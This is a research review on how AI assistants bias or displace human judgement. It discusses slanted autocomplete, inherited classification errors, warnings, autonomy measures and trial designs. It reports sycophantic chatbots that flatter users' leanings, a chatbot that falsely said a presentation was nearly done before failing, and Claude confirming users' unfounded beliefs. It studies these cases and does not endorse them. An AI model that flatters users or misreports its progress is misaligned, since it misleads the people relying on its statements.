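*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, published in March 2026 by several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some had an AI assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without it. Those with the assistant ended up almost half a point more in favour of testing, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. If nearly half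 of them had moved one step, for example from "not sure" to leaning towards yes, the average would have shifted by about that much. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the others because these people chose their own group. Some may have ignored the suggestions because they already agreed with them and had plenty to say.

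The second experiment dealt with that problem by measuring 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the opinions of people without one did not change.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that most denied it had influenced them. However, the suggestions were not all neutral facts. In the article's example, the assistant completed a sentence by stating that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, which is a disputed legal claim. The experiments therefore tested slanted argument, and their results may not apply fully to an assistant that selects among undisputed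 facts.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't show why attitudes changed. People may have adjusted their stated opinion to match what they had just written, or inferred their opinion from it. Or the assistant's arguments may have come to mind more easily afterwards. That effect could fade within hours, but someone who has come to see herself as an opponent of the death penalty might remain one.

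### Learning a bias from repeated answers

An AI that gives answers without arguments can also bias people's later judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder.

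The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on those answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad". The system exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If answers were completely random except that 53% were "more sad", a system that predicted at random in the same proportions would match about 50.2% of them, while one that always predicted "more sad" would match 53%. When the researchers trained a system on answers like these, it predicted "more sad" every time.

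Fifty new people then judged 300 sets, answering each one before they saw the system's answer, so they could not have been copying its answer to that set. Before the system appeared, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 50.7% in the first block of 50 sets with the system and 61.4% in the last, about three-quarters of the way to the system's own rate.

These people had shown a slight bias at the start of the session, but it had disappeared with practice before they encountered the system. So the AI brought back a bias they had already corrected, rather than magnifying an existing one.

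When another group saw answers from people instead, their judgements did not become more biased. This was partly because the people's answers were less biased than the system's, but the label also mattered. Participants who believed the system's answers came from a person reached only 55.3% in the last block, and those who saw people's answers labelled as an AI's reached 54.6%.

People can learn from a good AI in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right, working for 30 rounds with each of three algorithms. With an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own tendency to overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. Glickman and Sharot calculated that the accurate and biased algorithms had influenced people equally, but participants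 thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

According to the calibration account, people should learn more from a reliable source than an unreliable one. These participants did not, though they saw only the algorithm's answers, not the correct ones. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI can be rational for people who believe it is better at the task than they are. The participants' mistake may have been to believe this about the algorithm, as with the people who trusted an unfamiliar chatbot on film questions.

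An AI can also bias people without answering any question. When Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the people it drew were white men. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing these pictures for a second and a half at a time. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, that share went from 28% to 27%.

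### Errors that outlast the AI

Those participants were still working with the AI when they adopted its bias, or had only just seen its pictures. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) took the AI away and tested whether people kept making its particular mistakes.

In one experiment, 199 people classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by a simple rule, such as "diseased if more than half of the cells are dark". Some of them had help from a simulated AI, which labelled 50 of 60 images correctly but was wrong about all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. People with the AI misclassified 35% of those ten images, compared with 6% among people without it. Everyone then classified 25 more images without the AI. People who had used it earlier got 18% of the 40%-dark images wrong, compared with 5% for the others.

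The second set also contained five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule did not cover and the AI had never labelled. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people had learned a general tendency as well as the AI's answer to one kind of image.

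In a further experiment, one group used the AI for 40 images and then worked alone for 40. They got 37% of the critical images wrong with the AI and 33% wrong without it. A second group, who worked in the opposite order, got 7% wrong alone and then 37% wrong with the AI, so practising the task first had not protected them.

This is much better evidence of compliance than a general drop in accuracy would be. Participants made almost no errors on the other images, so they could still apply the rule and were still trying to. They also had no good reason to believe the AI on the critical images, because they could see that most of the cells were light. Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to prevent compliance, since 58% of its users in the first of these experiments and 81% of participants in the second said they had detected errors.

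Vicente and Matute write that such biases can influence people "in the long term", but they tested people right after removing the AI. Some participants may have needed a few minutes to start examining the images properly again. The fall from 35% to 18% in the first experiment fits that explanation, although there was hardly any fall in the second.

### Do warnings help?

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), the same researchers repeated the tissue task with warnings. One experiment told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and told others that 80% were correct, which is the same information. The other two experiments gave a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and their sessions lasted about 14 minutes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of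 image that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What people were told | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
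| | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

After the AI was turned off, people who had been warned about its errors did better than unwarned people in all three experiments, by 9 to 14 points. The differences in the first and third experiments could be due to chance, but because all three pointed the same way, the warnings probably gave some protection. They did little while the AI was on in the third experiment, where warned users still made eight times as many of these errors as people who worked alone. The first two experiments also found no clear effect of warnings on the images with equal numbers of cells.

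Williams-Ceci's team told some writers before they started that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards, but both groups' attitudes shifted as much as everyone else's. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. Someone who distrusts a label on a tissue image can look at the cells again, but there is no rule for checking an argument about fracking. To correct for its slant, a reader would have to think of the arguments the assistant left out.

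People can resist an AI more easily when it argues openly and they have a reason to suspect its motives. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to move them towards the consensus among economists and had instructions to stay truthful. Warning people that its training data favoured the opposing party made ChatGPT less persuasive. But the arguments they resisted were ones that most economists would accept, and a warning does not improve people's calibration if it makes them reject good and bad arguments alike.

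### When the AI adopts the user's framing

In the writing experiments, the researchers set the AI's slant in advance, but ordinary chatbots often adopt the user's slant, which is known as sycophancy. Jakesch and colleagues ran into this problem while building their assistant. When a user argued strongly against its assigned position, GPT-3 began to continue the user's argument, so the researchers had to insert another hidden instruction just before the user's latest sentence.

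Sycophancy makes agreement hard to interpret over long periods. Suppose that after a year our loan officer agrees with her chatbot on 95% of applications. She may have come to accept its judgements, or the chatbot may be agreeing with her because she mentions which way she is leaning before she asks. In the second case she hasn't deferred to the chatbot, though the reasons it gives her may have made her overconfident. A researcher can distinguish the two cases only by recording which way she leaned before the conversation.

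*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment with 1,510 US adults in March 2026. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to invest, or how much tax someone owes. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The median session lasted 60 minutes.

The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow, as it should have if people took what the chatbot said at face value. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

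Another version of the chatbot had instructions to make users feel confident in their leaning, which raised the supporting share to 77%. The gap barely shrank with this version. More flattery therefore reduced the benefit of the conversation, but it did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone.

The researchers suggest that people expect some sycophancy and allow for it. Suppose a chatbot raises five considerations, and usually four support the user when she is right and three when she is wrong. A user who knows this will treat three supporting points as a reason for doubt, while a newcomer will see a majority in her favour. If the researchers are right, experience with AI should help. The gap did shrink more among participants who used AI at least weekly, which supports the calibration account, although frequent users may have differed from the others before they used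 a chatbot.

The gap between people who lean in opposite directions can shrink because their judgement improves or because they all simply accept the chatbot's view. The gain in accuracy on the objective questions shows that participants learned something true. The question of how much to give a stranger has no correct answer, so the smaller gap there could reflect good advice or a shared willingness to go along with it. Participants became more confident on both kinds of question.

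Sycophancy may also do more harm in personal matters. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who discussed a past quarrel with a sycophantic AI were less willing to make peace than people who talked to an AI designed to be the opposite. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than thinking alone. Riva and colleagues report that people in such research trusted sycophantic models more and preferred them. In the experiment with 30 decisions, however, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful. This may be because people want accurate information when they estimate a tax bill but support when they describe a quarrel.

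### Persuasion or compliance?

People can change their minds for good reasons, so a change in attitude alone is weak evidence of compliance. Researchers need controls to show what caused the change.

| Experiment | Opposite slants at random? | Same content without the AI? | New cases judged independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues: social media | Yes | No | No |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues: public issues | No, one slant per topic | Yes, a list of arguments | No |
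| Glickman and Sharot: faces | No | Partly, the AI's answers labelled as a person's | Yes, during use |
| Vicente and Matute: tissue images | No | No | Yes, after the AI was off |

In Williams-Ceci's experiment, writing with an AI assistant changed people's minds more than reading a list of the same arguments did, so the assistant had an effect beyond the arguments themselves. But people may skim a list and read suggestions more closely when they appear where they are about to write. Part of the assistant's extra effect may therefore have come from arguments that would also have convinced a careful reader of the list.

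Randomly assigning participants to opposite slants can also answer the objection that they changed their views because they learned something true. If an experiment pushes everyone towards the view that social media is harmful, a critic can say that it is harmful and that participants learned this. But if a group given the opposite slant moves the other way, the two groups can't both be moving towards the truth.

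Even so, each participant may have reasoned sensibly from what she had read. A loan officer isn't careless if she approves the bakery's loan after seeing only its strengths, with no reason to think that the AI has left anything out. Compliance is a better description if she knows that the AI selects its points and still makes no allowance for it. Williams-Ceci's warned participants were in roughly that position, and their failure to adjust is the best evidence of compliance in the writing experiments. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a biased source can still make a good argument. A warned writer might discount the assistant but still find its point about the Eighth Amendment convincing.

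Testing people on new cases avoids much of this difficulty, if the cases have correct answers. The tissue AI gave only labels, not arguments, and participants had a rule for telling when a label was wrong, so good reasons can't explain why they kept making its mistakes. The evidence for compliance is therefore stronger for these simple judgements than for opinions on public issues, where AI's effects may matter more.

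None of these experiments exposed people to an AI for more than one session. Williams-Ceci's second experiment spanned weeks only because the researchers measured opinions weeks before the session, and Dolan notes that it did not test whether the shift lasted or would grow with repeated use. In the face experiment, the bias was still growing when the session ended, but nobody checked whether it lasted until the next day.

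Some evidence of lasting influence comes from medical practice. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the AI used and begun to apply them. Whether that made them better or worse doctors would depend on how good the criteria were.

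## Do people feel autonomous when they defer?

Someone who follows an AI's advice may still feel that the decision is her own. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan call this feeling autonomy in self-determination theory, their psychological account of motivation. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) defines it as experiencing one's actions as "volitional and self-endorsed". The theory treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, along with competence (a feeling of mastery) and relatedness (connection with other people).

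Autonomy in this sense doesn't require people to decide alone. Suppose two loan officers both follow an AI's recommendation. The first follows it because she has looked at the AI's record and wants applicants to get accurate decisions, so she is acting autonomously. The second disagrees with it but follows it because his manager questions every override, so he isn't acting autonomously.

Control is the power to change what happens. A passenger who chooses to take a taxi has autonomy but little control over the driving. The sense of agency differs from both. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) quotes a definition of it as "the registration that I am the initiator of my actions". The colleague who approves a loan under pressure knows that he approved it, so he keeps his sense of agency even though the pressure reduced his autonomy.

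Researchers often blur these distinctions. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction from 32 years of research. Many used "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably, for anything from the feeling of having caused an event to a match between outcomes and a person's values. Few defined the terms. Two studies that report a rise in "agency" may therefore have measured different things.

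### Asking people how free they feel

People who complete need-satisfaction scales rate statements about their experience. On the 2015 Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, they rate how far they feel a sense of choice in what they take on and how far most of what they do feels like an obligation.

The Index of Autonomous Functioning (Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan, 2012) measures autonomy as a lasting disposition. Its 15 statements cover whether people's decisions express their values, whether they take an interest in their own reactions, and whether they give in to pressure. A loan officer scores higher if she agrees that her decisions represent what matters most to her, and lower if she agrees that she does things to avoid feeling bad about herself. Because the statements are about life in general, her score might hardly change even if she stopped making any real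 decisions about loans.

The Sense of Agency Scale has a similar limitation. People rate 13 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me". When 91 students answered again after two months, their scores on the scale's two parts correlated at 0.78 and 0.74 with their earlier scores. Tapal and colleagues wanted this stability because they were measuring general beliefs, but it makes the scale poor at detecting how one tool affects someone's sense of agency at work.

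Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, therefore adapted the scale to household robots. They asked 21 people to imagine using four robots and to answer six questions about each on a five-point scale. A robot that the user steered by remote control scored about 0.9 points higher than a self-operating robot that the user had taught, and about 1.9 points higher than one that the manufacturer had programmed. Participants apparently cared more about who had set the robot's instructions than about who was steering. But they never used the robots, and the survey took only about 30 minutes.

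*Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2026) presents separate scales for loss of autonomy and loss of control. In its surveys, loss of control mattered more to people considering self-driving cars, while loss of autonomy was prominent for automated shopping, where choices express a person's tastes. A researcher who asks only about control may therefore miss what people mind about an AI that chooses their gifts or writes their letters.

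### Measuring agency without asking

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that people barely notice their sense of agency while they act, which makes it hard to report. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of it that don't depend on a questionnaire. The best known is intentional binding, in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time than they really are.

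*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure, in which a participant watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and reports where it was when she pressed a key or heard a tone. In some trials the press or the tone happens alone, and in others the press causes the tone. Suppose the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the press. If she judges the press to be 15 milliseconds later than when it happens alone, and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the gap she perceives has shrunk by 60 milliseconds. Researchers take this shrinkage, called binding, as a sign that she felt she had caused the tone. Tapal and colleagues cite a flight-navigation experiment in which binding depended on how much manual control people thought they had, so the measure looked promising for research on automation.

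The meaning of binding is now in doubt. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, compared it with another indirect measure, the tendency to hear sounds as weaker when one has caused them. The two measures did not correlate significantly with each other or with people's reports of their sense of agency. A 2026 virtual-reality experiment, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, did not reproduce binding at all. At the longer delays, the perceived gap between movement and outcome shrank more after passive movements than after active ones.

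Even a valid version of the test would cover only a fraction of a second, so an officer who clicks "approve" without opening the file could still show strong binding between her click and the computer's beep.

### Do explanations make people feel less free?

*The Transparency Paradox* reports an experiment in which 557 business students made organisational decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received detailed reasons for each recommendation and others received very little explanation. Those with detailed reasons rated their autonomy at 3.73 on average, compared with 3.84 for the others.

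This difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one with the detailed reasons would report less autonomy about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about a third of a standard deviation.

The effect was larger among men (0.137 points) than women (0.063), and it reversed among students who scored high on openness to experience. With this many participants, the gap between men and women could easily be due to chance.

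Both groups had an AI, so the experiment can't show whether using one made anybody feel less autonomous. It also measured a momentary feeling about a few decisions, which is weak evidence about months of use. Detailed reasons may have made students feel less autonomous by leaving them less of the thinking they wanted to do themselves. Or the reasons may have made the AI's influence easier to notice, in which case the students who reported less autonomy were describing their situation more accurately.

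### Daily users who feel more capable

People who use AI every day often report feeling more able to shape their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants, who already used a chatbot daily, recorded three experiences with AI in a video diary and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. The researchers spoke to 12 of them again later.

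People reported a stronger sense of agency more often than any other experience. The researchers sorted these gains into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating institutions. For example, a father in Singapore said he could now judge the clinicians who treated his autistic son. Participants reported gains with institutions least often, and most felt no more able to influence society.

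Errors did little to discourage these people. One business owner asked a chatbot to make an investor presentation. After repeated messages that the work was nearly done, the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot. She estimated that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

Continuing to use an unreliable tool can be sensible if what it saves outweighs the harm from its errors, and one salesman described weighing the two. But a medical student who had relied on an invented figure in some investment advice laughed it off and said the mistake had not made him more cautious. Beacock and colleagues did not test whether users got better at spotting errors, so we can't tell from their interviews whether continued use reflected calibration or compliance.

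Participants who doubted their own judgement often deferred more to the AI, even when they felt that using it had increased their abilities. Participants with unstable lives and little support used AI for more personal matters and reported the largest gains.

"Agency" in this study means a general feeling of being able to act, which is closer to competence than to autonomy in self-determination theory. *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) surveyed students about both competence and autonomy, and found that they credited chatbots mainly with relieving feelings of incompetence and with only moderate gains in autonomy. It surveyed them once, so the results show only how much students thought they had changed.

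The ethnography also recruited people who had kept using AI, so it may have missed those who stopped because they felt diminished by it. Researchers from Google's Jigsaw unit and the consultancy Gemic carried out the study, and Google sells a chatbot. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may come with a later loss of ability.

In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. Those who felt more able to shape its output also felt more in control and reported larger gains in what they could do. This could mean that control helps people get more from AI, or that confident people rate everything more highly.

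### A semester of surrendered judgement

Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 students in a Canadian software course who used AI throughout a semester-long team project. Some students let the AI make design decisions and then write code that they could not evaluate. When the code went wrong, they didn't understand it well enough to fix it, so they relied on the AI even more. They felt ashamed, frustrated and detached from their work, and one called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter".

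The researchers found this only in students' written answers and focus groups, not in responses to their multiple-choice survey questions. People may therefore score normally on a standard scale while having serious trouble.

Cassee and colleagues suggest that deadlines undermined the students' autonomy, and that working with an AI that seemed to know more than they did made them feel less competent. This is an interpretation, and the study had no group without AI. Some students regained their judgement after the teachers relaxed the deadlines and taught a session on working with AI. These students made the AI work in small steps that they could test, or asked it to explain its code.

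The students may have noticed their dependence because broken software, unlike most bad advice, is hard to ignore.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Transcripts offer another way to study autonomy, since they record what people asked for and how they replied. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. A conversation can contribute to this in three ways:

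- Reality distortion: Claude confirms a user's unfounded belief that her colleagues are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion: a user asks whether her partner is a bad person and adopts Claude's verdict in place of her own standards.
- Action distortion: a user sends her sister a message that Claude wrote, although it doesn't express what she wanted to say.

A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what she did next, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to lead to distortion. They separately looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief, or who regretted a message and wrote "it wasn't me". The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

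| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last figure can exceed the one beside it because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential. Including those, about 1 conversation in 200 had the potential to distort beliefs, and about 10% of these showed signs of having done so. About 1 in 110 had the potential to distort actions, and about 2% of these showed signs of having done so. Most conversations with either potential therefore contained no evidence of harm.

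Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because many people never return to tell Claude that they regret something. But misclassification could make the figures too high. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and if it wrongly flagged one in 2,000, those errors alone would produce nearly all the apparent cases of reality distortion. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would also be within one level of every conversation that people had rated none, mild or moderate.

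The potential for distortion was concentrated in personal matters. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The researchers sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Changes in topic did not fully explain the rise, because the share also grew within the riskiest topics. But the people giving ratings may have changed over that period, and fewer may have complained about simple failures as Claude improved. The researchers also followed conversations rather than individuals, so they couldn't tell whether anyone deferred more after a year than at first.

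Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They did so less often than average when there were signs that their value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. These lower ratings are less informative than they look, because regret was one of the signs, and people who regret a conversation will rate it badly. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, which suggests that they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

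As the maker of Claude, Anthropic has an interest in reporting low rates of harm from Claude. It employed two of the study's four authors and used one Claude model to rate conversations with other Claude models. The researchers published their rating instructions, so other developers can apply them to their own chatbots, but outsiders can't check the study's ratings because the conversations are private.

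According to Anthropic, users in these conversations were "voluntarily ceding" their agency, since they asked questions such as "what should I do?" and mostly accepted the answers. But choosing to ask for something doesn't mean endorsing the result. A woman who freely chooses to ask Claude to write to her sister may still wish afterwards that she had written the letter herself. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is disempowering only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their values.

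### What does a high autonomy score show?

Suppose that after a year with the AI, our loan officer strongly agrees that her lending decisions are her own. She may agree because she studied the AI's record and freely chose to defer to it.

She may also not have noticed its influence, like the people who wrote with a slanted assistant and denied that it had affected them. She could sincerely endorse her decision to approve the bakery's loan even if she had read only about the bakery's strengths. *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026) points out that generative AI can extend what people can do, but also reduce their autonomy when it structures their choices in advance. The first effect is much easier to measure with a questionnaire than the second.

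It is harder to judge whether an officer is autonomous when she has absorbed the AI's criteria and now believes in them. People often take on standards from parents, teachers and colleagues, and according to self-determination theory they can make those standards their own. Many philosophers add that a person's endorsement must not come from manipulation or anything else that bypasses her reflection, a condition they call procedural independence. An autonomy scale relies on the officer's own report of whether she endorses her decisions, so it can't detect influences she doesn't know about.

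Researchers could tell our officer how the AI selects its facts, then ask her again how autonomous she feels. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people chatted with an AI companion for a month, then took part in interviews that gradually revealed the strategies its designers had programmed into it. If our officer reread her files knowing how the AI had selected the facts, and stood by her decisions, her high score would be much stronger evidence of autonomy.

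A low autonomy score is no easier to interpret, because a loan officer who argues all day with an AI that repeatedly prompts them to accept its recommendations may feel under pressure and still judge every loan well.

### Can deferring wrong the person who defers?

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that some deference to machines compromises a person's autonomy. They distinguish someone who follows a machine without looking at available evidence against its output ("weak" automation bias) from someone who considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway ("strong" automation bias). They regard the weak form as negligence and focus on the strong form.

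One of their examples is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. The AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows the AI's data contain too few gig workers, but he defers because the AI is usually accurate. He ignores a specific reason to doubt it in this case.

People sometimes follow an AI against their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance. In 67 cases, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct one 38 times, so in these cases they would have done slightly better by keeping their own assessments.

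The paper gives three arguments that such deference undermines autonomy. The simplest is about consistency. A radiologist sees a lung nodule with spiky edges in a patient with a long history of smoking, and judges that it is probably not benign. The system classifies it as benign, so she sends the patient home, acting against her own belief.

But she also believes that the system is usually right. If she reads 80% of scans correctly, the system reads 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the system will be right in about 83% of their disagreements. She can therefore conclude, without contradicting herself, that the nodule is probably benign. Sending the patient home would still be a bad decision, because a 17% chance of missing a cancer justifies another scan. She can defer to the system on the diagnosis and still decide for herself what to do. Jovchevski and colleagues accept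 that this argument applies only when the person is confident in her own assessment.

Their next argument covers less confident people. An autonomous person must be able to revise her beliefs, so if she keeps giving up correct answers for the system's wrong ones and her trust never falls, something has gone wrong with that ability. Deferring to a single wrong answer isn't enough to show this, since even a good system makes some errors. She must also have had a chance to discover the errors, because otherwise her unchanging trust reflects a lack of feedback more than a lack of autonomy.

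The third argument concerns institutions. If an employer requires staff to justify every override of the AI in writing, they will challenge it less, get less practice and lose confidence in their own judgement. Eventually they may stop seeing themselves as having the authority to decide. This would be a loss even if nobody complained, and staff who no longer expect to decide anything might not report it on a questionnaire.

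Relying on others is also ordinary. Patients take medicines whose chemistry they can't check, and pilots trust their instruments in cloud. Someone can conclude that a surgeon knows more than she does without losing her self-respect, and she may be right. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deference can be rational, particularly when a system clearly outperforms people at a task they can't verify. The institutional argument is therefore strongest when people become less confident than their ability warrants. A loan officer who still judges loans well but no longer believes she can has been wronged in a way that one who sees her limits accurately has not.

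Deference can also wrong other people. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when a decision could gravely affect someone's life, the person making it owes a justification based on the facts of the case, and that it isn't enough to say the system is usually right. But a patient may care more about a correct diagnosis than about whether a doctor reasoned it out. A doctor who insists on her own judgement when the system's is better puts her patients at greater risk of a wrong diagnosis.

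### Pairing reports with behaviour

Neither a high nor a low score shows how well someone judges, so researchers should record some behaviour alongside each report. The table gives examples for our loan officer.

| What she reports | What to record as well | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses to follow the AI | Whether she follows it less after learning that its accuracy has fallen | She follows it out of habit |
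| Her decisions reflect her values | Her priorities, written down before she sees the AI's summary, and how well her decisions fit them | The AI's framing has displaced her priorities |
| She is in control | How often she changes recommendations that are wrong | She has control but doesn't use it |
| AI has made her more capable | How well she assesses similar applications without it | She is more capable only while she has it |

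A mismatch would not prove that anything is wrong, because the officer may depart from her written priorities when the AI raises a good point that she had missed. Researchers should ask her why she departed from them. They should also record how much she uses the AI instead of asking her to estimate it, because people's expectations of their own use fell well short of other people's actual use. They should collect her ratings before telling her how she performed, because learning that she approved six bad loans would probably make her feel less in control than she did when she approved them.

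## Which experiments could tell calibration from compliance over months?

To find out how months of AI use affect someone's judgement, researchers need to compare long-time users with people who have just started, people who have just stopped and people who never had the AI. All 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 looked at repeated exposure. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, the longer studies have looked at how people rely on the AI over time, not whether they can still reason without it.

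### Four effects

Suppose a lender compares four groups of loan officers six months into a trial. Let Y(past, now) be a group's share of right decisions, where "past" and "now" are each 1 if the group had the AI at that time and 0 if it didn't.

| Group | Notation | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | Y(0,0) | 70% |
| Using the AI for the first time | Y(0,1) | 80% |
| Has had the AI for six months | Y(1,1) | 84% |
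| Had the AI for six months and has just lost it | Y(1,0) | 66% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which here are:

- immediate effect: δ = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 10 points
- habituation effect: Δ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) = 4 points
- global effect: τ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 14 points
- skilling effect: λ = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = −4 points

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the first-time users cancel out:

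δ + Δ = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = τ

This sum excludes the skilling effect, so an AI can help officers by 14 points while they have it and still leave them 4 points worse without it.

Most trials aim to estimate only the global effect, but the same global effect can result from very different changes over time. An effect of 14 points might combine an immediate gain of 20 with a habituation loss of 6. The AI is then becoming less useful, and the lender should find out why. Or first-time users might do 3 points worse with the AI and then gain 17 as they learn to use it. In that case, the lender should train new users before they handle real applications.

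First-time users also help explain changes over time. If the global effect grew from 10 points in the first month to 14 in the sixth, officers might have learned to use the AI better, or the later applications might have suited it better. Officers who start using the AI in the sixth month face the same applications as experienced users, but without the experience. In the example, the immediate effect in that month is still 10 points, so the whole increase comes from habituation.

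### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which keeps all four groups available throughout. Some people always have the AI, some never have it, some start at different times and some stop at different times. The table shows a three-month version with 200 officers.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Off | Off | Off | 45 |
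| Always | On | On | On | 37 |
| Start in month 2 | Off | On | On | 32 |
| Start in month 3 | Off | Off | On | 37 |
| Stop in month 2 | On | Off | Off | 23 |
| Stop in month 3 | On | On | Off | 26 |

In month 3, the researchers estimate the habituation effect by comparing the "always" group with the officers who have just started using the AI. They estimate the skilling effect by comparing the officers who have just stopped with the "never" group. The same officers can serve in more than one comparison. For example, those who stop in month 3 have had the AI from the start, so they count as long-time users until then.

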